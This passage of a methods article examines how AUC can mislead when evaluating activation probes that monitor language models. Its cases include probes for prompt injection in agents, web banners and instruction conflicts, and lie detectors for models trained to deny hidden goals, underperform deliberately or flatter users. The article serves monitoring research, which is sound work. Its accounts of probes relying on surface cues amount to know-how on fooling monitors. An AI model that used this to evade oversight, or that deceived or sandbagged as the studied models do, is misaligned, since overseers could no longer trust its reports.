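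The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Its training data contained every combination of format and purpose, so format no longer predicted the label. But the conversational test items all came from one dialogue dataset, and a language model had written all the reformatted requests. The probe could have learned to recognise those sources rather than a prompt's purpose. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four groups, so the result can't rule this out.

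### Probes for injected instructions

The most thorough experiment on matched negatives concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested probes that flag such text, running six open-weight models about 23,000 times each on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking.

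In the usual evaluation, a positive case is the moment just after the agent has read text containing an injection. The negative cases are other moments from the same attacked runs, when the agent is usually at a different point in the conversation and has just read a different amount of text.

To measure how well these differences predict the label, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that didn't come from the model's activations. Four described the position in the conversation, such as the step number, and three were lengths of text. The classifier's AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that also appeared in the training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes, which read activations, had AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86.

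They then built five kinds of test case for the same moment of the same task:

| Test case | What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real attack | Text with an injected request in a formatted block | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The same request without the formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | The text with nothing injected | No |
| Look-alike | The formatted block with a harmless notice inside | No |
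| Harmless instruction | A request to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

The clean twins come from separate runs without an attack, so the conversation before them could differ, but in a check on four of the models, 85% to 89% of pairs matched token for token except for the injection. Against clean twins, the AUC of the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. It stayed above 0.5 largely because an injection makes the text longer.

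The standard probe's median AUC over the six models fell from 0.99 in the usual evaluation to 0.87 against clean twins, in applications it had trained on. The probe was the same, so the drop comes entirely from the choice of negatives. Kale and Vishwanath also trained two new probes with a more strongly regularised logistic regression, one on the standard data and the other on that data plus clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks.

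| Applications | Probe | AUC against clean twins | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In training data | Standard | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| In training data | New method, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 97% |
| In training data | New method, matched negatives | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 96% |
| New | Standard | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 95% |
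| New | New method, standard data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 89% |
| New | New method, matched negatives | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 58% |

These are medians over the six models, with each probe at its default threshold. In familiar applications, the best probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than the standard probe's, but 0.05 of that came from the change of method. Comparing only those two probes would nearly double the apparent gain from matched negatives. The matched negatives had a larger effect on false alarms. All three probes scored near 1.00 in the usual evaluation, so it couldn't show any of these differences.

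Adding each kind of negative mainly made the probe rely less on the cue that kind shared with the attacks. Adding only clean twins to the standard data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but on look-alikes only from 96% to 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes to 12% and on twins to 37%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut false alarms on twins only to 45%, so the twins helped largely because they matched the attacks' position, not just because they were clean.

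The look-alikes also helped more with one format than with others, because they all imitated a single style of attack. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other styles, the best probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications.

A classifier that only counted words and word pairs in the latest text, trained on the same cases, had an AUC of 0.99 against clean twins, so even the AUC of 0.98 isn't evidence that the activations reveal more than the text. Some of the success in familiar applications may also come from account details that AgentDojo reuses from one attack to the next, which can serve as a cue because clean twins and look-alikes don't contain them.

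New applications don't share those details, and the matched negatives improved the ranking much less there. With the same method, the median AUC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92. For Qwen3.5-9B it was 0.84, compared with 0.98 in familiar applications. Few harmless cases set off the probe, but it missed 42% of plain-text attacks. Its scores were lower overall in new applications, so some of these misses are due to the threshold. Training on three applications instead of two changed the AUC against clean twins by at most 0.04.

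*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a similar limit with text classifiers. Training on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, nearly eliminated false alarms on other prompts of that kind. But most of the false alarms on security-related prompts from public collections remained, and adding more of the written examples didn't solve the problem. A classifier can apparently learn to recognise a researcher's hard negatives without learning what makes a prompt harmless.

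### Three more AUCs from one probe

Matched negatives can also show which cue a probe uses. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied attacks that place a banner of text on a web page used by an agent that operates websites from screenshots. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, separated steps with this banner from clean steps with an AUC of 0.998. When the negatives were only clean versions of the same steps, the AUC was 0.997, so position in the task didn't explain the high AUC.

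They then placed three harmless banners on the same screenshots, in the same position, size and colour, and scored them with the same probe.

| Negative cases | AUC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean steps | 0.998 | 0.991 to 1.000 |
| Banner with scrambled text | 0.489 | 0.327 to 0.647 |
| Banner with a harmless instruction | 0.718 | 0.585 to 0.867 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.990 | 0.970 to 1.000 |

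The probe easily distinguished the attack from a blank rectangle but not from gibberish, so it seems to respond mainly to text in a banner. Each of the four AUCs is valid for its own negatives. An ordinary evaluation would include only the first, which suggests a far more capable detector than the second does.

The test set had just 20 attacks and 20 banners of each harmless kind, and the interval for scrambled text is wide enough that the probe may have a modest ability to detect meaning. The scrambled text kept the attack's characters and punctuation, so a probe that responds to those would also fail to distinguish it from the attack. The harmless instructions came from only five sentences. When Li, Fan and Zhuang compared each attack only with the harmless instruction on the same screenshot, the attack scored higher in 18 of 20 pairs, a within-item AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.718 when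 they pooled the screenshots.

They didn't retrain the probe with the harmless banners as negatives, so their experiment shows what one probe learned from clean steps and attacks, but not whether the activations contain a better signal. In the small model above, the experiment corresponds to the first row of the table and has no counterpart to the second.

### What the test set reveals without activations

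A metadata baseline is a classifier that uses only information such as prompt length or task name. It is a better reference point than chance because it measures how well one can predict the label without reading the activations.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied a probe for conflicts between system and user instructions. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions and combined them with 50 tasks and various ways of phrasing each side. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, so they sampled equal numbers of each outcome. With randomly shuffled labels, a probe's balanced accuracy was 0.494 to 0.498, about chance. But their metadata baseline, a classifier that used no activations, reached 0.80.

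The best probe's AUC of 0.97 is 47 points above chance but 17 above the baseline. The simplest probe, which used the difference between the two classes' average activations, scored 0.81, which is 31 points above chance but only one above the baseline. On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the best probes were 20 and 16 points above their baselines.

Those 17 points may still overstate what the activations add. Suppose a model prefers JSON to prose, whichever side asks for it. Whether it follows the system prompt then depends on the combination of instruction pair and order. The baseline had one weight for each pair and a single order weight shared by all 41 pairs, so it couldn't represent a different preference for each pair. A baseline with a separate weight for every combination might score well above 0.80. More generally, a probe that beats a metadata baseline may still rely on cues that the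 baseline omitted or combined too simply.

A baseline can also be unfairly strong. Li, Fan and Zhuang tested attacks hidden in the text that accompanies a web page, and their metadata baseline had an AUC of 1.000, against 0.705 and 0.771 for the probes. One of the baseline's four features was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack, so it reveals the label by construction. A monitor in ordinary use has no clean version to compare with, so the perfect score doesn't show that a practical length check would beat the probes.

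A probe's apparent value depends on the baseline it is compared with. In one of Li, Yang and colleagues' scenarios, probes had an AUC about 0.4 higher than a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Compared with the best of several specialised safety classifiers, the probe was ahead by only 0.018 in detecting harmful requests and behind by 0.010 in predicting harmful replies. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts when a model's answers to physics questions depend on a misleading shortcut. The probe beat a classifier based on word counts by 0.11, but its lead over a measure of the model's uncertainty was 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

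Within-item scoring controls for item identity more directly. For the instruction conflicts, one could compare only prompts that have the same pair of instructions, in the same order and phrasing, but different tasks. Every feature in the metadata baseline is then constant within a group, so the baseline's AUC there must be 0.5, even if its classifier uses combinations of features. Many groups might drop out, though, because AUC requires both outcomes, and a model that follows the user 90% of the time often produces only one in a group.

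Matching test cases by item does not remove surface cues that vary within an item. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, used probes to predict whether a program written by a language model would pass its tests. The best within-problem AUCs for six models ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82. These AUCs compare programs written for the same problem, but a working program may still look different from a broken one, for instance by being tidier.

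To reduce that cue, Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and compared versions that passed with versions that failed. For one model, DiffuCoder-7B, the AUCs on two sets of programs were 0.670 and 0.692, so something other than general style seems to contribute. But in a separate comparison, its probe had an AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for the model's own uncertainty. That comparison used only 95 attempts at 19 problems, but it gives little reason to think the probe adds much.

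### The same denial from two models

The strongest evidence against a surface-cue explanation comes from a test by Hollinsworth and colleagues in which both classes have the same text. Two versions of Qwen3.6-27B deny having the same hidden goal. Only one was trained to pursue it, so its denials are lies and the other's are true. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, which left transcripts with the same structure. A probe separated the true denials from the lies with an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

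Length, format, topic and position can't explain this result. The remaining difference is the model. Each version has its own small set of added weights, which could change its activations in ways unrelated to lying. For example, training one version to promote a product might raise its probe scores on every subject. The probe would then separate the two models' denials perfectly without detecting a lie.

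The probes are unlikely to have learned to recognise a model. For the hidden-goal tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained them on activations from the trained version of the model, which processed both the honest and the dishonest replies. The model was therefore the same for both labels and couldn't be used to predict them.

They also balanced the training data against several other cues. Honest and dishonest cases were equally common, and the researchers controlled for length and number of messages. In most of the data, a user asks the model whether its previous answer was accurate. The set includes "yes" and "no" after both true and false answers. A "yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, so neither the reply nor the earlier answer alone predicts the label. The researchers included replies both from the model that was supposedly speaking and from elsewhere,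 so that the source wouldn't become a cue.

Balanced training doesn't rule out an accidental shift in scores between the two models. Asking both about a second goal that neither has would test for this. Both denials would be true, so a probe that detects lies should have an AUC of about 0.5 between them. The AUC will be high there too if one model scores higher whether or not it is lying.

The model that promoted a fictional cloud company only to business customers offers a partial check on whether differences between models explain the probe's score, because its weights are the same for business customers and free users. The probe's AUC for separating denials of this goal from honest denials of other goals fell from 0.997 with business customers to 0.75 with free users, and the share of denials it flagged fell from 94% to 2%. A constant difference between models can't produce that change.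 But 0.75 is still well above chance, so something about this goal raises the score even when the denial is apparently true. The cause could be the topic of the question, or some trace of the goal that the model retains with free users. Differences between the models might account for part of the 0.995, but probably not most of it.

### Negatives harder than those in use

Matched negatives and look-alikes can also make a probe seem worse than it would be in practice. Shire and Kim warn against treating their hard harmless prompts as a sample of ordinary traffic. Their best text classifier wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31% of security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of prompts written to resemble attacks. If 2% of a service's harmless prompts resembled the security-related ones from public collections and the rest were ordinary, the classifier would wrongly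 flag about 1.8% of all harmless prompts.

The same arithmetic applies to AUC. In the earlier example of easy and hard negatives, the first probe would have an AUC of 0.82 on a test set with equal numbers of each. If 2% of the negatives in use were hard, its AUC would be 0.98. The lower figure would help someone looking for the probe's weaknesses, but it would badly underestimate how well the probe ranks ordinary traffic.

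Matching can also remove information that a monitor could legitimately use. If injected text makes documents in a company's traffic longer, length helps to find it, at least until attackers adapt. A test against negatives of equal length doesn't measure this benefit.

Kale and Vishwanath's probes show how this can reverse a comparison. In new applications, they set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of the application's normal text. The standard probe then caught a median of 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 74% for the probe trained on matched negatives. Most clean twins fell below this strict threshold, so the standard probe's reliance on position did little harm. The two probes sent similar numbers of cases for a second check, about 23,000 and 21,000 per million.

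That similarity depends on how often harmless instructions appear. Kale and Vishwanath projected that if half of the normal text contained a harmless instruction, the standard probe would send 81,000 cases per million for a second check and the other probe would send 45,000. A company choosing between the two would need to know how much of its traffic contains such instructions.

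## Verification bias and uncertain labels

Even a well-chosen test set can give a misleading AUC if its labels are missing or wrong. Labels come from a reference standard, such as a biopsy in medicine. In probe research, the standard might be the wording of a prompt, a human reader or a second language model. Good reference standards are expensive and leave some cases undecided. Researchers therefore check only some cases, drop the undecided ones or accept labels that contain mistakes, and any of these choices can change a probe's AUC.

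### Checking flagged cases more often

Suppose a company runs a deception probe on 2,000 conversations, 200 of which contain a lie. At the company's threshold, the probe has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so it flags 160 of the lies and 180 of the honest conversations. Staff read all 340 flagged conversations and a random 10% of the other 1,660. On average they would find:

| | Lies | Honest conversations |
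| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, all read | 160 | 180 |
| Not flagged, read | 4 | 162 |
| Not flagged, unread | 36 | 1,458 |

The company knows the labels only in the first two rows. Sensitivity there is 160/164, or 0.976, and specificity is 162/342, or 0.474. Their average, which is the AUC at this single threshold, is 0.725 instead of the true 0.85. This error, called verification bias, arises because a conversation's chance of having its label checked depends on the probe's result.

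Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It estimates how common positives are among the checked cases with each test result, then applies those rates to all cases with that result. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases. Among those that staff checked, let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the positives and $r_1$ and $r_0$ the negatives. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the corrected sensitivity as

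$$\widehat{\text{Se}} = \frac{n_1\,\dfrac{s_1}{s_1+r_1}}{n_1\,\dfrac{s_1}{s_1+r_1} + n_0\,\dfrac{s_0}{s_0+r_0}}$$

In the example, the flagged term is 340 × 160/340 = 160 and the unflagged term is 1,660 × 4/166 = 40, so the sensitivity is 160/200, or 0.80. The same calculation for negatives gives a specificity of 1,620/1,800, or 0.90. Weighting each checked case by the inverse of its chance of being checked gives the same values, with flagged cases counted once and unflagged cases ten times. The AUC is then the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with each pair weighted by the product of its two cases' weights.

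The correction can change estimates substantially. Arifin and Yusof apply it to data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Doctors sent 30% of patients with a positive scan for angiography, the invasive reference standard, but only 3.5% of those with a negative scan. The correction lowers sensitivity from 0.975 to 0.819 and raises specificity from 0.144 to 0.592, so the average of the two rises from 0.56 to 0.71.

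Verification bias can also raise the AUC. If a probe has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.96, their average is 0.78. Checking every flagged case but only a quarter of the rest makes both appear to be 0.857. The diagnostic odds ratio stays at 36, because checking fewer unflagged cases shrinks $s_0$ and $r_0$ by the same factor. This may be why Lijmer and colleagues found that partial checking had no effect on the odds ratio (relative odds ratio 1.0, interval 0.8 to 1.3). Pavlou and colleagues warn that the odds ratio can hide biases that push sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions.

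### Limits of the correction

The corrected sensitivity in the example depends on four missed lies. By chance, staff could easily have found two or six, and the correction would then have given a sensitivity of 0.89 or 0.73. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients in which the test's true AUC was 0.750 and doctors checked 10% of patients, mostly those with high scores. In five runs on the same patients, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. Over 2,000 runs it averaged 0.758, so the correction had little bias, but the middle 95% of results spanned 0.577 to 0.860. A study that checked everyone could have been as precise with about 100 patients.

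The correction also assumes that, among cases with the same test result, the chance of being checked doesn't depend on the true label. Suppose the company's staff pick unflagged conversations that look suspicious, and so find 20 of the 40 missed lies among the 166 they read. The correction treats those 166 as a random sample, scales the 20 lies up to 200, and gives a sensitivity of 160/360, or 0.44, which is much too low.

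If staff record what made them suspicious, analysts can apply the correction separately to conversations with and without that feature. Otherwise, analysts can try a range of assumptions about how much more likely staff were to read a lie than an honest conversation, and report the range of accuracies. *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status* (2024) instead includes the true label in a statistical model of which conversations get checked, so the estimated AUC depends on that model being right. Choosing the unflagged cases at random, as in the first version of the example, ensures that Begg and Greenes's assumption holds.

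### Other ways of selecting cases and labels

Researchers usually label the whole test set in probe experiments, so verification bias in the strict sense is mainly a risk for a company that calculates accuracy from the alerts its staff have reviewed. However, several related faults appear in studies of probes and other detectors.

| Fault | Version in research on detectors | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
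| Checking flagged cases more often | Staff review a probe's alerts and little else | Possible |
| Dropping borderline cases | Researchers keep only replies that are clearly honest or clearly deceptive | Documented |
| Keeping only cases where the model obeyed | Researchers discard replies in which the model didn't lie as intended | Documented |
| Using different reference standards | Replies with one provisional label get a second check and the others don't | Documented |
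| Letting the label share information with the detector | The label depends on the same text that the detector reads | Documented for detectors that read written reasoning, possible for linear probes |

Dropping borderline cases removes many wrong labels, which brings the AUC closer to its true value for the remaining cases. It also removes hard cases, which raises the AUC, as it did for the antibody tests. These two effects are hard to separate. In one of the hidden-goal tests in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a denial as deceptive only if one judge found the hidden behaviour in the model's previous answer, another judge called the denial a lie, and a monitor flagged the model's written reasoning. Those positives are probably real lies, but the test doesn't measure how well a probe detects lies that one of these three checks would have missed.

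Counting only cases where the model obeyed the instruction has a similar effect. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. This is better than labelling by the instruction alone, but if a model lies only when an instruction affects it strongly, the remaining positives will have an unusually strong trace of the instruction. Cooney and colleagues discarded replies when the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, and left out one trained model that didn't lie consistently.

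A large study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism used different reference standards for different patients. Of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had angiography. The researchers judged the other 74 free of embolism because they showed no signs of one for a year. Pavlou and colleagues report that a normal scan was right 91% of the time when only the angiography patients were counted, and 96% when both groups were. Lijmer and colleagues found that using different standards multiplied the diagnostic odds ratio by 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3). *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which tests detectors of false statements by language models, has a similar fault, because a judge model labelled every answer but only those it called false got a second check. The researchers discarded an answer if the second check disagreed.

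When a label shares information with the detector, the comparison is partly circular. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on models trained to deny a hidden behaviour. A language model that read the tested model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while the other three detectors, two of them probes, scored between 0.50 and 0.65. But the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the replies were lies, and they acknowledge that this favours the reasoning-based detector. The probes read other tokens, so they didn't have this advantage. Their AUCs were 0.91 and 0.87 on prompted lies, and 0.75 for both on these trained lies. A linear probe would have a similar advantage if researchers used its scores, or those of a similar probe, to decide which labels to review.

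### Random label errors

Suppose a fraction $a$ of the cases labelled positive are really negative, and a fraction $b$ of those labelled negative are really positive. If the wrongly labelled cases are a random sample of their true class, the measured AUC is the weighted average over pairs of types. Let $A$ be the AUC with correct labels.

| Case labelled positive is really | Case labelled negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
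| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive | negative | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| positive | positive | $(1-a)b$ | $1/2$ |
| negative | negative | $a(1-b)$ | $1/2$ |
| negative | positive | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

Adding up the rows and subtracting one half gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac12 = (1-a-b)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove an equivalent formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. With 10% of the labels wrong in each class, an AUC of 0.95 would appear as 0.86, and a perfect probe couldn't score above 0.90. In general, the highest possible AUC is $1-(a+b)/2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the fractions of wrong labels in the two classes.

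*Max-pooling Network Revisited* reports that its judge agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. Of the 952 answers the judge labelled false, humans labelled 83 correct, and of the 901 it labelled correct, humans labelled 4 false. That makes $a$ 0.087 and $b$ 0.004, so if the errors were random, a perfect detector would have an AUC of 0.954. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' work on lie detectors in preference learning, the judge agreed with a human on 86% of 50 replies, with an interval from 76% to 94%. If the human was always right and the errors were random and equally common in both classes, a perfect detector would have an AUC of 0.86.

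Label errors also make the measured AUC depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of the cases in each true class. In a balanced test set, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.05, and a true AUC of 0.95 is measured as 0.905. With 200 positives among 2,000 cases, the judge labels 190 positives correctly but also labels 90 negatives as positive, so almost a third of the labelled positives are wrong and the measured AUC falls to 0.80. A probe could therefore seem much worse on a rare behaviour than on a common one, even if its true AUC and the judge's error rates are the same for both.

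Random label errors don't change which of two probes has the higher AUC on the same test set, because they shrink both AUCs toward 0.5 by the same factor. But they can make a comparison between two test sets misleading if one has noisier labels, as a set of uninstructed lies probably does.

Real labelling errors often cluster in borderline cases. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), humans and a judge model decided whether a language model had given up its position under pressure. Two people labelled 30 replies with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.395, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The judge's kappa with each person was similar, at 0.405 to 0.469, and most disagreements concerned partial surrender. If such cases also get middling probe scores, mislabelling them lowers the AUC by less than the formula predicts.

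### Errors that follow a cue

Label errors can inflate the AUC if they depend on something the probe detects. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, the judge's errors were typically on true answers that were hedged or incomplete. A probe that responded to hedging would give the hedged ones high scores, which would match the judge's wrong labels and raise the AUC.

As an exaggerated example, suppose there are 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest replies, and half of each are hedged. A judge mislabels 60% of the hedged honest replies and 60% of the unhedged lies, and gets everything else right. Then 30% of its labels are wrong, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.4, and 80% of the replies it labels as lies are hedged, compared with 20% of those it labels as honest.

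| Probe | AUC with correct labels | AUC with the judge's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detects only hedging | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Detects lies perfectly | 1.00 | 0.70 |

With these labels, a useless probe scores higher than a perfect one. A second judge would reveal the problem only if it wasn't also biased against hedging. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine, where a test looks worse than it is if its errors are independent of the reference standard's, and better if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

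When cases are labelled by instruction instead of behaviour, the label errors depend on the prompt. Let $d_h$ be the rate at which a model lies when instructed to be honest, and $d_d$ the rate when instructed to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that, if the two instructions are equally common, the instruction label matches whether the model lied in a fraction $\frac{1}{2}[(1-d_h)+d_d]$ of cases. If $d_h$ is 2% and $d_d$ is 80%, they match in 89% of cases. A perfect lie detector would then have an AUC of 0.89 on the instruction labels, while a probe that detects only the instruction would have an AUC of 1.

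Comparing lies with truthful answers given under the same deceptive instruction removes that advantage. *The Truth Was Never Gone* made this comparison in a simple game, using probes trained to detect deceptive instructions. Only two of its five test sets had at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers. The AUCs on those two sets were 0.607 and 0.080, so the probes didn't consistently rank lies above truthful answers.

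Even when every label is correct, it can be unclear what a probe has learned. In the same game, a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true value from the answer the game prescribes, because the two always match. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for the two labels must add up to 1. For a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to every rival, the AUC was 0.006 for the true value and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value with an AUC of 1.000. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, but the result shows that an AUC near zero doesn't mean the model no longer represents the true value.

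### A lie-detection study that revised its labels

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) shows how uncertain these labels can be. Its dataset contains about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings designed to produce lies. The settings included pressure to contradict known facts, deliberate underperformance, agreement with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy) and false explanations of how the model had reached an answer. The basic procedure was to ask a question neutrally to learn what the model believed, then ask it again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, the second was a candidate lie.

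GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about the correct answers, and Hopkins and colleagues removed borderline cases. About 25% of labels changed. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a statement differently if the prompt presents it as the model's own, 46% changed. Random variation explains many of the original mistakes, because a model may change its answer by chance when asked again, and every change towards the user's opinion was initially labelled as sycophancy.

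The evidence for the revised labels was also limited. Hopkins and colleagues compared five judge models with one human annotator on about ten examples per category, and chose GPT-5 because it agreed with the human most often. It agreed on 100% of the sycophancy examples, 80% of the factual lies, 70% of the false explanations and 60% of the games. With ten examples, 70% agreement is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The human comparison didn't include self-sycophancy.

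Hopkins and colleagues used the data to fine-tune Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on both halves, with equal numbers of lies and truthful replies. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught deliberate underperformance, except for one trained on false denials of an ability involving ASCII text, which transferred well to deliberately bad chess.

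Unlike linear probes, these detectors are trained by fine-tuning, which changes the language model itself. Hopkins and colleagues caution that methods based on internal representations may do better. Their findings about labels apply to both kinds of detector, because both require labels for which replies are lies.

Random label errors alone probably can't explain the drop from 0.95. They would reduce a true AUC of 0.95 to 0.725 only if $a+b$ were 0.5. But a detector can reach 0.95 on the lie types used in training only if $a+b$ is at most 0.1 for those types, so the labels of the held-out types would have to be far noisier. Errors that follow a cue could plausibly explain the drop. If many cases labelled as sycophancy are just agreement, a detector can learn to recognise agreement, score well on more cases of the same type and fail on other lies. The AUC of 0.95 also comes from a dataset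 without borderline cases, so it may be too high even for familiar lies.

### When the true label is unclear

More careful judges won't help if the facts don't settle whether a reply is deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which the paper defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

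Some deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. To test this, researchers would need to vary the information the model has about Alice's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

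Models may also treat a scenario as fiction. In one example from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and pulse, then falsely said that everything was secure. When asked who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. MASK counts the reply as dishonest, but the model may have been playing a part, as an actor does, without trying to deceive anyone.

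The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini admit it was not. But in MASK scenarios, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always worked. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was sincere, and a probe that scores the claim as honest is right even though it is labelled dishonest.

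Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each useful but insufficient.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect statements the model knows to be false | Easier to produce than strategic deception | Reflexes, roleplay and changed beliefs still make some labels unclear |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Usually clear when the model states its intent | Unstated deception gets an honest label |
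| Train a known belief into the model | The researcher chooses the belief | Someone still has to check that the model holds it |
| Study behaviour outside constructed tests | Actions can reveal beliefs better than words | There are more alternative explanations |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can test it without labelled examples of strategic deception |

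Cooney and colleagues tried to meet some of these objections. Besides checking their models' written reasoning, they tested the hidden beliefs indirectly. For example, a model trained to believe that the user was a woman had to translate a sentence whose French grammar depends on the speaker's gender. In the two versions based on Qwen 3.6 27B, the models used the intended gender in 78% of these tests on average. This is better evidence of a belief than a single statement, but they admit that it is partly circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires some way of detecting the lie. Their test set can therefore contain only lies that are detectable in some setting.

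One reply is that detecting known falsehoods avoids part of the problem, because a researcher needn't establish why the model said something it believes to be false, or whether it had a plan. Smith and colleagues accept that this is a promising target. A deceptive model could mislead people without saying anything false, but they suggest asking it follow-up questions and checking whether those answers are lies. This still requires knowing what the model believes when it speaks. Hopkins and colleagues claim only that, in their factual cases, something has gone wrong if a model says one thing when asked neutrally, says the opposite under pressure, and then insists on it, whether or not that counts as lying.

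The problem is also smaller for instructed behaviours that don't involve belief. A program can check whether a reply is in JSON, as in the experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, without any assumptions about what the model thinks. For test recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a sign, which gave them a label for each answer, though the label is only as reliable as the training.

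## What an AUC near 1 conceals

Two probes can both have an AUC of 1.00 on correctly labelled cases and still differ greatly in how well they would work as alarms. AUC can't exceed 1, so once a probe ranks almost every pair correctly, further improvement hardly raises its AUC. This is called saturation, and it is common in tests that use easy contrasts.

### How the scale runs out

In the binormal model, AUC depends only on the separation, which is the number of standard deviations between the average positive and negative scores. The last column below gives the sensitivity at a threshold that flags 1% of negatives.

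| Separation | AUC | Misordered pairs | Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.921 | 1 in 13 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1 in 59 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1 in 430 | 95% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1 in 130 million | 100% |

Increasing the separation from 3 to 4 standard deviations adds only 0.015 to the AUC, but at this threshold it cuts the share of missed positives from 25% to 5%. The extra separation needed to raise the AUC by 0.01 depends on the starting AUC. Raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.76 takes 0.045 standard deviations, while raising it from 0.985 to 0.995 takes 0.57, about 13 times as much.

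Small test sets make this worse. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, a probe with a separation of 6 would misorder an average of 0.1 pairs out of 10,000. On most test sets of that size, it and a probe with a separation of 8 would both have an AUC of exactly 1. A single odd negative that outscores every positive would lower either probe's AUC by 0.01, which is more than the true difference between their AUCs.

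When the two classes in a test set are easy to tell apart, AUC can't rank probes, layers or models, because very different ones can all score near 1. Hai and Li's probes tied at 1.000 on marked sentences, although some separated the classes much more widely than others. Kale and Vishwanath's injection probes tied near 1.00 with very different false-alarm rates.

### A probe chosen by its tie-break rule

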